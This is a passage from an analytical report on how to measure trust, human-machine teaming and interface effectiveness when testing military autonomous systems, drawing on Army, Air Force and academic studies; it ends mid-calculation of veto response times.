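That null result is weaker evidence than it looks. Porter and Fealing correlated trust with how sharply a person's use of manual sorting increased as the penalty rose, which is closer to a measure of caution than of reliance. The penalties also had little effect on behaviour, with the average share who chose to sort by hand staying between 56% and 69%. Porter and Fealing still recommend wide use of TOAST to predict whether users will accept new systems, but their experiment gives little support for that.

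Rewording a scale to suit a particular weapon can also make it less reliable as a measure of trust. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering parts of the Jian scale can easily undo its validation. Replacing "the system" with "the robot" probably does no harm, but an Army team that drops the items about deception has made a new scale and needs to validate it again.

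### The Army's study of 114 soldiers

For its part in CaTE, the Pentagon's centre for calibrated trust, the Army tried to write a questionnaire from scratch to measure trust in armed robots. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) thought existing scales were too general for battle and noted that researchers had validated them mostly on civilians or on young military personnel with little experience of soldiering. They collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six kinds of event.

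| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered trust questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Wargamed two missions without robots, then with the armed drones and four-legged robots projected for 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Assembled equipment, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures | After each of four demonstrations |
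| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot | After the simulation |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks | Before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises | Before and after training, and after the exercises |
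| Live fire | 24 | 18 used a drone that dropped training rounds; six used an armed four-legged robot | Before and after training, and after hands-on use |

The researchers took the terrain and scenarios for the virtual environment from the earlier exercises, and included mistakes that operators and machines had made in the field. Eleven of the soldiers in the force-on-force exercise belonged to a platoon that used the armed drone and answered questions about trust throughout, so the team could follow the same people from before their training to the end of the company missions.

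The live-fire event came closest to a test of calibration. Mezzacappa and colleagues divided the 18 drone users into three groups, who used the drone with different levels of success. If the soldiers' trust was calibrated, those who saw the drone do worst should have trusted it least afterwards. The exercise stopped when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users zeroed the weapon (adjusted its sights to where the rounds land) and finished a round of practice. The researchers call the drone failures an important data point on trust, but the failures are at least as informative about the drones' trustworthiness. Any scores from the last questionnaire will reflect the broken equipment as well as the planned success rates.

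The team consulted experienced soldiers at West Point, the Army's academy, to write the new questionnaire. Its questions compared the machine with a "battle buddy" in life-or-death tasks, such as staying concealed, giving covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding fire on friendly troops. The soldiers answered on a 1-to-5 scale, as true or false, or in a few words of their own.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis on answers from a total of 67 participants in the force-on-force exercise, the engineering event and the virtual environment. It produced four factors. The first concerned following the mission plan and working properly, the second negligence or danger, and the third how the machine compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because it consisted of positive questions about trust that counted negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may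 not be a clear measure of trust". They suspected that the cause was questions that were confusing or asked about two things at once. For instance, a soldier who thinks a robot is accurate but dangerous has no good answer to "Is the robot accurate and safe?"

The small sample may also have contributed to the failure, since factor analysis is unstable with few respondents, and these 67 had used different machines in different settings. Questions that experienced soldiers find realistic do not necessarily form a scale, and a programme that skipped the factor analysis would have had no sign that its trust score was wrong. The 2025 paper is an overview without trust scores for any event or group. The team was still collecting and analysing data, and hoped to complete a full interpretation with future CaTE funding.

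### Good gunnery and low trust at Fort Carson

An earlier Army trial does give scores. At Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, a platoon tested armed robotic combat vehicles, which soldiers controlled from inside modified armoured vehicles. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) followed 12 soldiers, of whom eight were operators and gunners for the robotic vehicles and four were crew for the control vehicles.

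Four robotic-vehicle crews each fired at targets in seven engagements. Each engagement was worth up to 100 points, and a crew needed 70 to qualify. The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements. Two crews qualified every time, with totals of 685 and 689 out of 700 (the paper gives the second total as 684, but that crew's seven scores add up to 689). A third crew did not qualify in one engagement and scored 600 overall. The least experienced crew scored 299 because it was slow to identify and engage targets.

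The crews scored much lower on trust than on gunnery. On a scale from 0 to 100, operators of the robotic vehicles rated their trust in the cameras and other awareness systems at 26 on average, and their gunners rated theirs at 51. Both groups also rated the vehicle from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Operators gave it 1.6 for trustworthiness, 1.9 for safety and 1.4 for autonomous capability, while gunners gave it 3.5, 3.7 and 2.0. The gap between operators and gunners could easily be due to chance, because the groups were small and their ratings varied widely (the standard deviation for the operators' 26 was 33).

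These results are compatible because the soldiers did many tasks by hand, so a good gunnery score reflects the crew much more than the autonomy. The soldiers also had reasons to be cautious. In discussions after the runs, they raised concerns about safety and reliability. Displays had technical faults, and safety limits slowed the vehicle when it drove itself. An operator who takes over the driving because the autonomous mode is slow may have no view about whether it is safe.

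A person's trust score may partly reflect the opinions of their crewmates. The gunners rated the vehicle's self-driving poorly although they never used it, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that they may have picked up this view from their operators. If so, two low scores from one crew are not fully independent, and a tester would do better to collect ratings before the crew members talk to each other.

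### What behaviour, speech and the body reveal

Because people cannot always report their own trust accurately, Razin and Alexander advise testers to combine surveys with behavioural and physiological measures. They cite a 2022 review of both kinds of method by Andrea Krausman and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory. Testers can take behavioural and physiological measurements without interrupting the operator's work, but they must then infer trust from the recordings through a series of steps.

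| What testers record | What they infer | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts advice without checking it | High trust | No time to check, boredom, orders |
| Operator checks advice before deciding | Moderate or low trust | Spare time, a rule that requires checking |
| Operator rejects advice unread or takes manual control | Low trust | Confidence in own skill, outdated advice, a slow machine |
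| Where and how long the operator looks | How closely the operator monitors the machine | A cluttered display, an unusual scene |
| Pupil size | Mental effort | Changes in light, fatigue |
| Heart rate and skin conductance | Stress, and from that distrust | Exertion, heat, enemy fire |
| Electrical activity in the brain | Reaction to a machine's error | Surprise of any kind, head and eye movement |
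| Words the crew use | Teamwork, and from that trust | The task, the number of targets, radio procedure |

*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) compared behaviour with trust moment by moment. The 28 participants, 11 of whom had served in the military, used four or eight simulated drones to find and supply tornado survivors. Software recommended flight paths, switching every three minutes between good recommendations and poor ones, some of which led into smoke or off the map. Participants pressed a key to raise or lower their trust rating on a scale of 1 to 5, both whenever they liked and in response to a prompt about every 30 seconds.

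Ratings and behaviour were modestly related. People accepted unread advice more often when they reported higher trust. But they read 81% of the 841 sets of recommendations before deciding, so accepting or rejecting advice unread, which is supposed to reveal trust most clearly, was rare. They rejected 96 sets unread and accepted only 23. The rejections may not show distrust, because one click cleared the whole list from the screen. The software also calculated each path from the drone's position when it made the recommendation and never updated it, so an old recommendation was often worth ignoring.

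When participants did read the advice, they accepted 71% of the good recommendations and 26% of the poor ones. Their trust ratings differed much less, averaging 2.98 in the first three minutes of a mission for people who began with good advice and 2.66 for those who began with poor advice. People who began with poor advice also rejected more of the good advice later in the mission. A tester who looked only at the ratings would have underestimated how well participants could tell good advice from bad. Participants did this by checking each recommendation, which requires little trust whether the advice is good or bad.

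Hartzler and colleagues think participants checked so often because they had time to. Pressure can have the opposite effect. Razin and Alexander cite experiments in which people in stressful situations followed robots that they did not trust or believe competent. In the study by Hartzler and colleagues, participants also often ignored the prompts for the live rating until a researcher reminded them aloud, and the reminders may have added to their workload.

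The same participants sat in front of an eye tracker and wore a wristband that recorded heart rate, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. The published analysis omits these signals, which would be hard to interpret as measures of trust. The eye tracker's software estimated mental workload from pupil responses, but an operator can work hard because the machine is untrustworthy or because there are eight drones to manage. Razin and Alexander describe physiological measurement of trust as an area of active research. For now, these sensors are better at detecting that something happened at a particular moment than that trust changed.

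Speech has similar limits. Brewer and colleagues transcribed four gunnery runs at Fort Carson and counted words of perception, such as "look" and "saw". These made up about 4% of the crew's speech in the lowest-scoring run and about 6 to 8% in the others, compared with 2.7% in ordinary language. The researchers propose such words as a possible indicator of how well a team works and perhaps of trust. With only four runs, poor performance could also explain the lower share, because a crew that cannot find its targets has less to say about seeing them.

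Recordings are more useful for explaining a decision than for scoring it. Mezzacappa's team fitted operators with body cameras, attached audio recorders to operators and commanders, and stayed with units for a month around the force-on-force exercises. If a soldier switches a drone to manual control, a trust score cannot explain why, but a recording of the crew complaining about glare on the screen may.

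### Comparing trust with the machine's reliability

These measures show calibration only if somebody also records how reliable the machine was. Fort Carson operators rated their awareness systems at 26 out of 100. That was a fair judgement of an unfinished product if the displays failed for most of the day, but severe under-trust if they failed once. Brewer and colleagues do not report a failure rate, so readers cannot tell which it was.

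Salehi (2024) found that a scorecard for AI decision aids could help designers build systems that people perceive as trustworthy. Higher ratings did not necessarily come with better joint performance, and how the scorecard relates to appropriate trust remained an open question.

Another problem with most questionnaires is that no point on a 1-to-7 scale corresponds to being right 95% of the time. The large differences between good and bad systems in the 2025 validation show that Jian scores move in the right direction, but not whether they moved far enough or whether people trusted even the bad system too much. To calculate a calibration gap, the tester has to ask for an estimate in the same units as the machine's measured performance. For example, the tester could ask a gunner how many of the next 20 boxes in smoke will be right. If the gunner says 17 and the robot gets 12 right, the gunner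 over-trusts it by 25 percentage points. The question takes a few seconds, and the tester can repeat it for daylight, for driving and for each software version.

TOAST or the short Jian scale can then help explain the gap. A gunner who strongly agrees with "I understand the system's limitations" and expects 17 correct boxes in smoke has misunderstood the robot and needs training on its limits. A gunner who expects 12 but approves every box anyway has a different problem, perhaps too little time or no better alternative, and that problem will show up only in the decision log.

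Testers also have to give trust time to settle. Porter and Fealing's participants reached a steady pattern of reliance after about 15 decisions on average, but that figure includes the 43% who never changed their pattern, and another 12% had not settled by the end. Soldiers who get one round of practice with an armed robot make far fewer decisions than that, and equipment failures will sometimes prevent further practice. A trial that ends with three broken drones can still supply evidence about calibration, provided someone recorded how many drops each soldier had seen succeed and fail before answering the last questionnaire.

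## Measuring how well humans and machines work together

An operator with well-calibrated trust can still work badly with a machine. A gunner may know exactly how often a robot is right, yet get its warning too late or assume it is watching a flank that it has left to the crew. These faults come from how the team works together, so testers who examine the soldier and the machine separately will miss them.

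### Why separate tests do not predict the team

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, sets out a framework for testing human-machine teams. In its example, an autonomous drone searches a collapsed building for survivors and alerts a ground robot, which pulls each one from the rubble and brings them to a human medic.

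Suppose the drone finds a survivor every two minutes for 20 minutes, and the robot needs ten minutes to deliver each one. Both machines pass their own tests. If the robot follows the alerts in the order they arrive, the tenth survivor, found at minute 20, reaches the medic at minute 102. If the alerts also include how badly each survivor is hurt, and the tenth is the worst case, the robot can go there next and deliver that survivor at minute 32. The drone, the robot and the medic are equally capable in both versions, so the 70-minute difference comes from the added information about injuries.

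Mission success can hide the same fault. If the tenth survivor has only a broken wrist, all ten may come out alive and the team passes. Or the medic may notice that the order is wrong and keep correcting the robot by radio, which works with ten survivors but perhaps not with 30. Wojton and colleagues therefore want testers to find out whether a team is effective beyond the task they watched. No set of measures can guarantee that, but a record of how the team worked shows whether a success depended on luck or on one overworked person.

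When the human and the machine both judge the same thing, such as whether a contact is hostile, the result also depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Let e_H and e_M be their error rates and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then:

P(both wrong) = e_H × e_M + ρ × √[e_H(1 − e_H) × e_M(1 − e_M)]

The table applies this to a human and a machine who are each right 80% of the time.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Team accuracy if it settles every disagreement correctly |
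|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 88% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Testing the operator and the machine separately would give 80% for each in every row. A team that settled disagreements by tossing a coin would also score 80% in every row, so making different mistakes helps only if someone can tell which of the two is right in a given case.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) builds on this formula to work out when a team can beat its better member. Its predictions of team accuracy correlated with the actual results at 0.94 and 0.91 in two image-labelling datasets. Its exact cut-off for ρ is less dependable because, for equally accurate members, the cut-off rises with accuracy in the paper's formula but falls in its explanation. The theory also covers only combining finished answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity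 in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a human and a machine that exchange information may settle on an answer that neither first proposed.

### Capability, interaction and performance

Wojton and colleagues call a human and a machine a team only if they pursue the same goal, affect the situation and coordinate their actions. A machine that needs direct instructions and performs only its assigned functions is a tool. A human and a machine that search separate halves of a disaster zone are not a team either, because they do not coordinate.

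The framework divides measurement into capability, which is what the members can do when they arrive, interaction, which is how they work during the mission, and performance, which is what results. Testers measure each for the human, the machine and the team. Wojton and colleagues list concepts for every cell but leave the choice of quantities to the tester. For the collapsed building, a tester might choose these:

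| | Medic | Drone and robot | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of practice casualties the medic sorts correctly by urgency | Share of buried dummies the drone detects in dust | Share of test messages that get through the rubble within five seconds |
| Interaction | Share of questions about the current situation the medic answers correctly | Drone battery left when the robot needs help | Minutes from the drone's alert to the robot setting off |
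| Performance | Share of casualties given the right treatment | Share of survivors the robot moves without further injury | Share of the worst injured who reach the medic within 30 minutes |

The medic and machine columns help a tester trace a poor team result to its cause. If the worst injured arrive late, the tester can check whether the robot set off late, and if so, whether the alert reached it. The cause may be the radio, even though the drone and the robot each did well alone. However, Wojton and colleagues note that a person or a machine can perform poorly without harming the team's result.

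According to research that Wojton and colleagues cite, performance improves as teammates intervene more in each other's work, but declines past a certain point. For example, a medic might save a life by redirecting the robot twice, but redirecting it every minute would keep it from reaching anyone.

The framework is also long, with about 25 measures for the team alone, and some, such as cohesion, are hard to quantify. According to Wojton and colleagues, no human-machine team had been through formal testing when they wrote it. The framework works best as a checklist from which a programme picks the few measures that fit its mission.

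### Situation awareness, workload, roles and communication

Situation awareness, in the engineer Mica Endsley's widely used definition, is perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Endsley's test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, stops a simulation at unannounced moments and blanks the screens. The tester then asks questions such as where the robot is, which survivor is worst hurt and where the robot will be in a minute, and checks the answers against the simulator's record. The same record can show whether the robot's map was right at that moment. The technique's main weakness is the interruption, which is awkward in a simulator and often impossible in a live exercise. The test also relies on memory, so an operator who doesn't remember a fact but knows where to look it up gets no credit.

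Wojton and colleagues name the NASA Task Load Index as the best-known workload scale. People rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. They usually give these ratings after the task, so an hour's work can get a moderate score even if ten minutes of it were overwhelming. The total also partly reflects how well people think the mission went, because success is one of the six ratings. Wojton and colleagues mention a single-question Air Force scale as an alternative, which is quick enough to use during a mission but cannot show whether the strain came from the display or from time pressure.

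Management researchers have measured role clarity since 1970 with Rizzo, House and Lirtzman's role ambiguity scale, which was written for employees and has six statements, such as "I know what my responsibilities are". All six are favourable, so somebody who agrees with everything appears to have a clear role. A worse problem for a mixed team is that two members can both be certain about their own roles and still be wrong about each other's. A tester can check this by listing the mission's tasks and comparing who the crew think is responsible for each one with what the software will actually do. If 17 of 20 tasks have exactly one owner, two have two owners and one has none, the score is 85%, but the three problem tasks are more useful to know about than the score. The Air Force could start such a list from one of its own models, which, according to the defence electronics association AFCEA,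 maps more than 50 command decisions to sort out which parts belong to humans and which to machines.

A common measure of communication is the anticipation ratio, which Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty used in research on naval teams in the 1990s. It divides the number of messages that give information by the number that request it. A team that sends 60 messages giving information and 20 requesting it scores 3, which suggests that members often supply what others need before they ask. But the ratio doesn't measure whether messages are true or useful. A drone that sent its battery level every second would greatly raise the ratio and might cause the team to miss an alert about a survivor.

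In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends measuring situation awareness, role clarity and communication rather than relying only on questionnaires about users' opinions. It criticises current practice for relying on single-use test cases that do not treat humans and machines as partners. It advises writing testable requirements for who has authority and when control is transferred, observing how well speech, gestures and visual signals convey intent, and repeating tests with operators who are stressed, busy or tired. For a human in the loop, testers should concentrate on whether the display supports an informed decision. For a human on the loop, they should check whether the system raises an alert when something is wrong and whether the person then takes over effectively. With nobody in the loop, they should check whether the machine stays within its commander's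 intent.

The department acknowledges that these tests take more time and money, and that they need specialists and facilities many programmes lack. The measures also need significant investment before anyone can rely on them. The methods assume that people respond predictably and that the system behaves stably, but the department concedes that both assumptions may fail under stress. This is a serious limitation for a combat system, and a reason to test fewer measures under realistic stress rather than many in calm conditions.

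### The team's gain over its better member

A single figure shows whether the partnership is worth having:

team gain = team's score − the better of human alone and machine alone

Many studies compare the team only with the human, which is an easier test to pass. The first two rows below come from experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* The third row describes the hypothetical operator who accepts a machine's labels for radar contacts in clear conditions and judges by eye in clutter.

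| Task | Human alone | Machine alone | Together | Improvement over human | Team gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |
| Labelling radar contacts | 75% | 77.5% | 85% | +10 points | +7.5 points |

On the hotel reviews, people did much better with the machine's help, but still worse than the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the machine at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it.

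The radar example shows that a gain can depend on which conditions a tester includes. The team only matches the machine in clear conditions and the operator in clutter, so its gain is zero in each condition. The overall gain of 7.5 points comes entirely from switching between machine and operator, so a trial held only in clear conditions would show no benefit.

In a small trial, luck is likely to have raised the better of the two solo scores, so the tester will tend to underestimate the gain from working together.

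In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, measuring differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). Teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of human and machine (g = −0.23). Compared with the better of the two, teams gained 0.46 when the human was stronger and lost 0.54 when the AI was. Teams also did worse on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, and slightly better on tasks that involved creating something, though that gain could have been due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how an armed robot with a human in the loop works.

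Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and extract 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. Teams again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Teams did better on both comparisons when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of dividing the work, but only three of its experiments fixed the division in advance.

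Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, so fewer than one in ten can be used to measure team gain. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, and they caution that studies in which the human and the AI divided the work may differ in other ways. Still, two largely separate sets of experiments now support the same main finding, and a programme should not assume that adding a human to a good machine improves its accuracy.

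Some teams do gain from combining people and machines. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order, using recommendations that came from a conventional algorithm through a language model. They scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of two other arrangements, one without the person and one without the language model. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. Ordering stock is very different from combat, but the experiment shows that giving a person the final decision does not necessarily worsen a capable machine's results.

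Team gain has limits as a test for military systems. Law or policy may require a human decision even where the machine is more accurate alone. In some missions, neither the human nor the machine can do the whole job alone, so there are no solo scores to compare with the team's. This is the case when a drone searches rubble for casualties and a medic treats them. Testers can instead compare the new team with the arrangement it would replace, such as a medic working with human searchers.

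### The Air Force's DASH-3 trial

The US Air Force has produced the best-known recent figures on military teaming in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week sprint, companies and a military software team build tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In the first sprint, in April 2025, battle managers began with their existing tools to set a baseline, according to ExecutiveGov. If battle managers always do the baseline first, some of their later improvement may come from practice.

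The second sprint, in July 2025, compared how crews matched weapons to targets with and without the software. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with that of humans. Researchers also collected data on workload and teamwork, but the department's account gives no figures for either. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told reporters that the software took about eight seconds to offer ten options, while operators took 16 minutes to offer three. Not all of the ten were workable, he says in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. One kind of mistake was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

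DASH-3 followed in Las Vegas, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain and tools from seven software teams. The task was to devise courses of action, which are sequences of steps such as moving aircraft to another base or arranging a long-range strike. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the official account published by the Air Force on January 5, 2026, confirms the figures in press reports. The best software produced plans in less than a minute, and 97% of them were viable and tactically valid. Humans typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

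These figures are good evidence that software can draft this kind of plan faster than people can, and probably better. Henley gives no score for people working with the software, so the figures don't show how well the two perform as a team. With humans at 48% and the best software at 97%, a team would have to score above 97% to show a gain. A crew that scored 90% with the software's help would nearly double the human score, but its team gain would be −7 points.

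The 97% is also the figure for the best software, and Henley does not give an average for the seven teams. The account omits how many plans the judges examined and whether they knew which plans came from software. Because the simulation could not fully include weather, staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Weather caused the mistake that Claude described in the previous sprint, so the software may not reach 97% on a cloudy day.

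Henley reports that operators' trust rose during the trial. One American lieutenant called some of the software's plans "80% solutions" and said they increased her trust. Her judgement may have been sound, but Henley does not report how many bad plans the operators accepted.

Reviewing very good software is difficult. Suppose the software offers 100 plans, of which 97 are viable, and a crew must approve or reject each. Approving everything gives 97 correct decisions. A careful crew that catches two of the three bad plans but wrongly rejects five good ones makes 94 correct decisions, a team gain of −3 points. But if approving a bad plan does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the errors add up to 30 units of harm without the crew and 15 with it. Whether the crew helps therefore depends on the relative harm of the two errors.

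Later trials have made the software more complex without publishing the missing comparison. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, which identified objects, matched capabilities to them and produced plans. One battle manager said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). That measures only speed, and linked tools can pass on each other's mistakes. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and any error spoils the plan, only 73% of plans will be sound. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a sprint in which crews and companies could immediately see measurements from runs with and without the new tools. Those measurements could show how much the tools help people, but the account doesn't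 include them.

To measure how well crews and software work together, the Air Force would need to score crews alone, software alone, and crews with software on comparable scenarios, vary the order, and hide the source of each plan from the judges. It already has the operators, the software and the simulator.

### Whether "team" is the right word

Some researchers think calling these arrangements teams is a mistake. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has long argued that designers should build powerful tools under human control rather than imitate a human colleague. The Department of Defense uses "team" throughout its guidebook but acknowledges that current autonomous systems cannot discuss, understand or explain detailed concepts as human operators do. Many of these systems would struggle to meet Wojton and colleagues' condition that team members coordinate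 their actions.

Whether people call a robot a teammate or a tool affects who takes the blame. A soldier who hears it called a teammate may feel that it shares responsibility for a wrongful killing, although nobody can punish a robot. Calling it only a tool may make its user seem fully in control, even though it can do something the user did not foresee.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes treating humans as handlers of autonomous systems, as with working dogs. A military dog is trainable and usually reliable, but nobody can see its reasoning and it sometimes disobeys. The handler is responsible for knowing when to let it off the leash. Wood prefers this comparison to two earlier ones. One likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, which raises further moral problems and suggests too much unpredictability. The other is the centaur, half human and half horse, which obscures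 that a machine may act apart from its human partner. Wood does not reject teaming, and he hopes people will eventually see these machines as collaborators. Cooley and Oswalt (2024), in *Employing Manned and Autonomous Machines*, also compared crewed and uncrewed partners to police officers and their dogs, but kept the word "team".

Wood thinks that handlers develop a feel, through familiarity, for when an animal is about to misbehave, and that regular users of a machine can do the same without understanding its inner workings. He accepts that familiarity does not always make people better at predicting behaviour and that some technical knowledge is also needed. Testers need to check whether a user has this feel, for instance by asking the user to predict the machine's next 20 actions and counting the correct predictions. An important weakness in the comparison with dogs is that a software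 update can change a machine overnight.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object to the common demand for "meaningful human control" of weapons because they think it assumes machines with little autonomy and humans who manage every step. They propose a model taken from the military, in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out how to proceed, much as a junior officer would. But they judge that machines can meet several principles of this style of command only in some contexts. Armies delegate in this way because commanders and subordinates trust and understand each other, and it is unclear what would replace that understanding when the subordinate is software.

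Each model suggests a different test. If the machine is a tool, testers should check whether it follows its user's instructions. A commander needs evidence that the machine stays within its stated limits when the plan breaks down. The handler model suggests approving a person and a machine as a pair, as police forces often do with dogs, and retesting them when either one changes. Retesting would be expensive for an autonomous weapon with frequent software updates, but it is worth doing whichever model is used.

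## Testing the interface

An interface is the screens, sounds and controls a crew uses to follow and direct a machine. Interface tests are meant to show whether a crew that accepts bad boxes in smoke is careless or has a screen that gives no warning.

### What the crew need to know

For MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, turned published research into general requirements for machines that work with people. Several of the requirements bear directly on trust. Applied to the armed robot, they come down to four things the crew should be able to learn from the screen:

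| What the crew need to know | Example on the robot's screen | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine is doing | The sector its cameras are scanning | The crew assume it is covering a flank that it has left to them |
| What it will do next | Its planned route and next target | An expected move looks like a fault, and the crew take over |
| How sure it is | "60%" beside a box in smoke | The crew treat every box alike |
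| Whether it is outside its limits | A warning that nobody has tested it in snow | The crew rely on performance that nobody has measured |

McDermott and colleagues also want the machine to draw people's attention to important changes and to let people stop or redirect it. They intend developers to adapt the requirements to each system after interviewing at least three to five experienced people in every role. Adapting them matters because a contractor can always claim to have met a general requirement for "appropriate transparency". A tester needs a specific requirement that the display could fail to meet, such as that nine in ten gunners can say, within five seconds of the smoke thickening, that the boxes have become unreliable.

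### Approval, monitoring and unsupervised action

The Department of Defense sets a different aim for interface tests at each level of human involvement but leaves much of the procedure to the tester.

When a human must approve each action, a tester can check whether the display supports an informed decision by keeping the robot's recommendation the same and changing the evidence. Counting how often gunners agree with the robot does not show this, because a gunner who never looks at the picture will still approve every correct recommendation. The tester could take 20 recorded scenes in which the robot has drawn a box around an armed enemy, and make a second version of each in which the figure carries a shovel. If gunners approve fire in 18 of the original scenes and 17 of the altered ones, they are following the box and ignoring the figure. If a larger picture cuts approvals of the altered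 scenes to four, the display was at fault, but if only extra time does so, the problem was the pace of the work. Each gunner should see only one version of a scene, so that nobody notices the change.

For a human who monitors, testers examine whether the system detects anomalies and raises an alert, and whether the person responds effectively. These steps form a chain:

share of faults corrected = share that trigger an alert × share of alerts noticed × share of noticed alerts answered correctly

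If the software raises an alert for 95% of faults, and the crew notices 80% of those alerts and responds correctly to 90% of the alerts it notices, the crew will correct about 68% of faults. Noticing has the lowest success rate, so a louder or better-placed alert would help more than a better fault detector. The calculation leaves out faults that an attentive crew might spot without an alert, so some test runs should include faults that trigger none. Testers should also count false alerts, because a crew that hears ten an hour will learn to ignore them.

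The interface matters even when no human supervises the robot, because the commander uses it to state the intent that the robot must follow. Before launch, a tester could ask the commander what the robot should do in ten situations that the order does not mention, such as a bus blocking the route or a target leaving the search area, and then stage all ten. If the robot's behaviour differs from the commander's answers, either the interface could not express what the commander wanted or the robot did not follow it. The Department of Defense expects unsupervised systems to need more realistic and changeable test scenarios than supervised ones. It also estimates that an autonomous system could face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions, so good results in ten situations justify approval only for similar missions.

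A system can pass at every level and still fail when control moves between them. The department particularly emphasises the change from unsupervised operation to human approval at critical moments. During a handover, the tester can stop the exercise, ask the crew who is driving and compare their answer with the robot's log. If the crew thought the robot was driving after it had released the controls, even for a few seconds, that counts as a failure, even if nothing was in the way.

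Written analysis can find some bad handovers before anyone runs a test. The department describes a team that applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding how control actions could become unsafe, to an autonomous system that was about to begin flight testing. The system had already been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The team found that some procedures for passing control between human and machine were ambiguous, and that a manoeuvre meant to make the transition safe might not do so. In all, it found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The method depends heavily on its users' skill and does not estimate how likely a failure is. It can identify which handovers to test, but not whether a person will have enough time.

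### The takeover test

Missile defence shows why the time available to operators should be tested separately. The Department of Defense warns that an incoming munition may leave an operator too little time to respond effectively, and that the operator may then trust the system blindly or refuse to trust it at all. This danger is familiar from Patriot's interface. Putting a person at the console satisfies a rule that requires human judgement, but that person may not have time to exercise it.

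A takeover test measures whether that chance exists:

1. Work out the time available, from the first moment the failure could be visible to the last moment at which an intervention would still prevent harm.
2. Inject a failure without warning while the operator is doing a normal amount of other work. For the robot, this could mean labelling a friendly vehicle as hostile, freezing a camera image or slowing the radio link.
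3. Record when the failure begins, when it appears on the screen, when the operator notices it, when the operator decides what to do, when the operator acts and when the machine obeys.
4. Repeat the test with different operators, failures and workloads. Include many runs without a failure, both to keep operators from expecting one and to count needless takeovers.
5. Compare the full distribution of response times with the time available. Count a failure that nobody noticed as a late response, since leaving it out would make the times look better than they were.

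The moment when a gunner notices a warning is the hardest of these to time. An eye tracker can show when the gunner first looked at the warning, but not when the gunner understood it, so testers may also ask crews to call out what they see.

Suppose the robot will fire ten seconds after it marks a target unless the crew veto the shot. These hypothetical figures are the average times from a test:

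| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Delay on the radio link, both ways | 0.5 |
| Noticing that the target is wrong | 4 |
| Deciding to stop the shot | 6 |
| Pressing the veto | 1 |
| **Total** | **11.5** |
| **Time available** | **10** |

If every response takes the average time, every veto arrives 1.5 seconds after the shot. The crew have a veto button and the documents describe a human on the loop, but in practice the crew cannot stop the shot, so a certifier should judge this robot as a system that fires without supervision.

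In practice, some responses will be faster than others. Suppose the standard deviations are 1.5 seconds for noticing, 2 for deciding and 0.5 for acting, and that the three times are independent. The standard deviation of the total is then:

√(1.5² + 2² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.5 seconds

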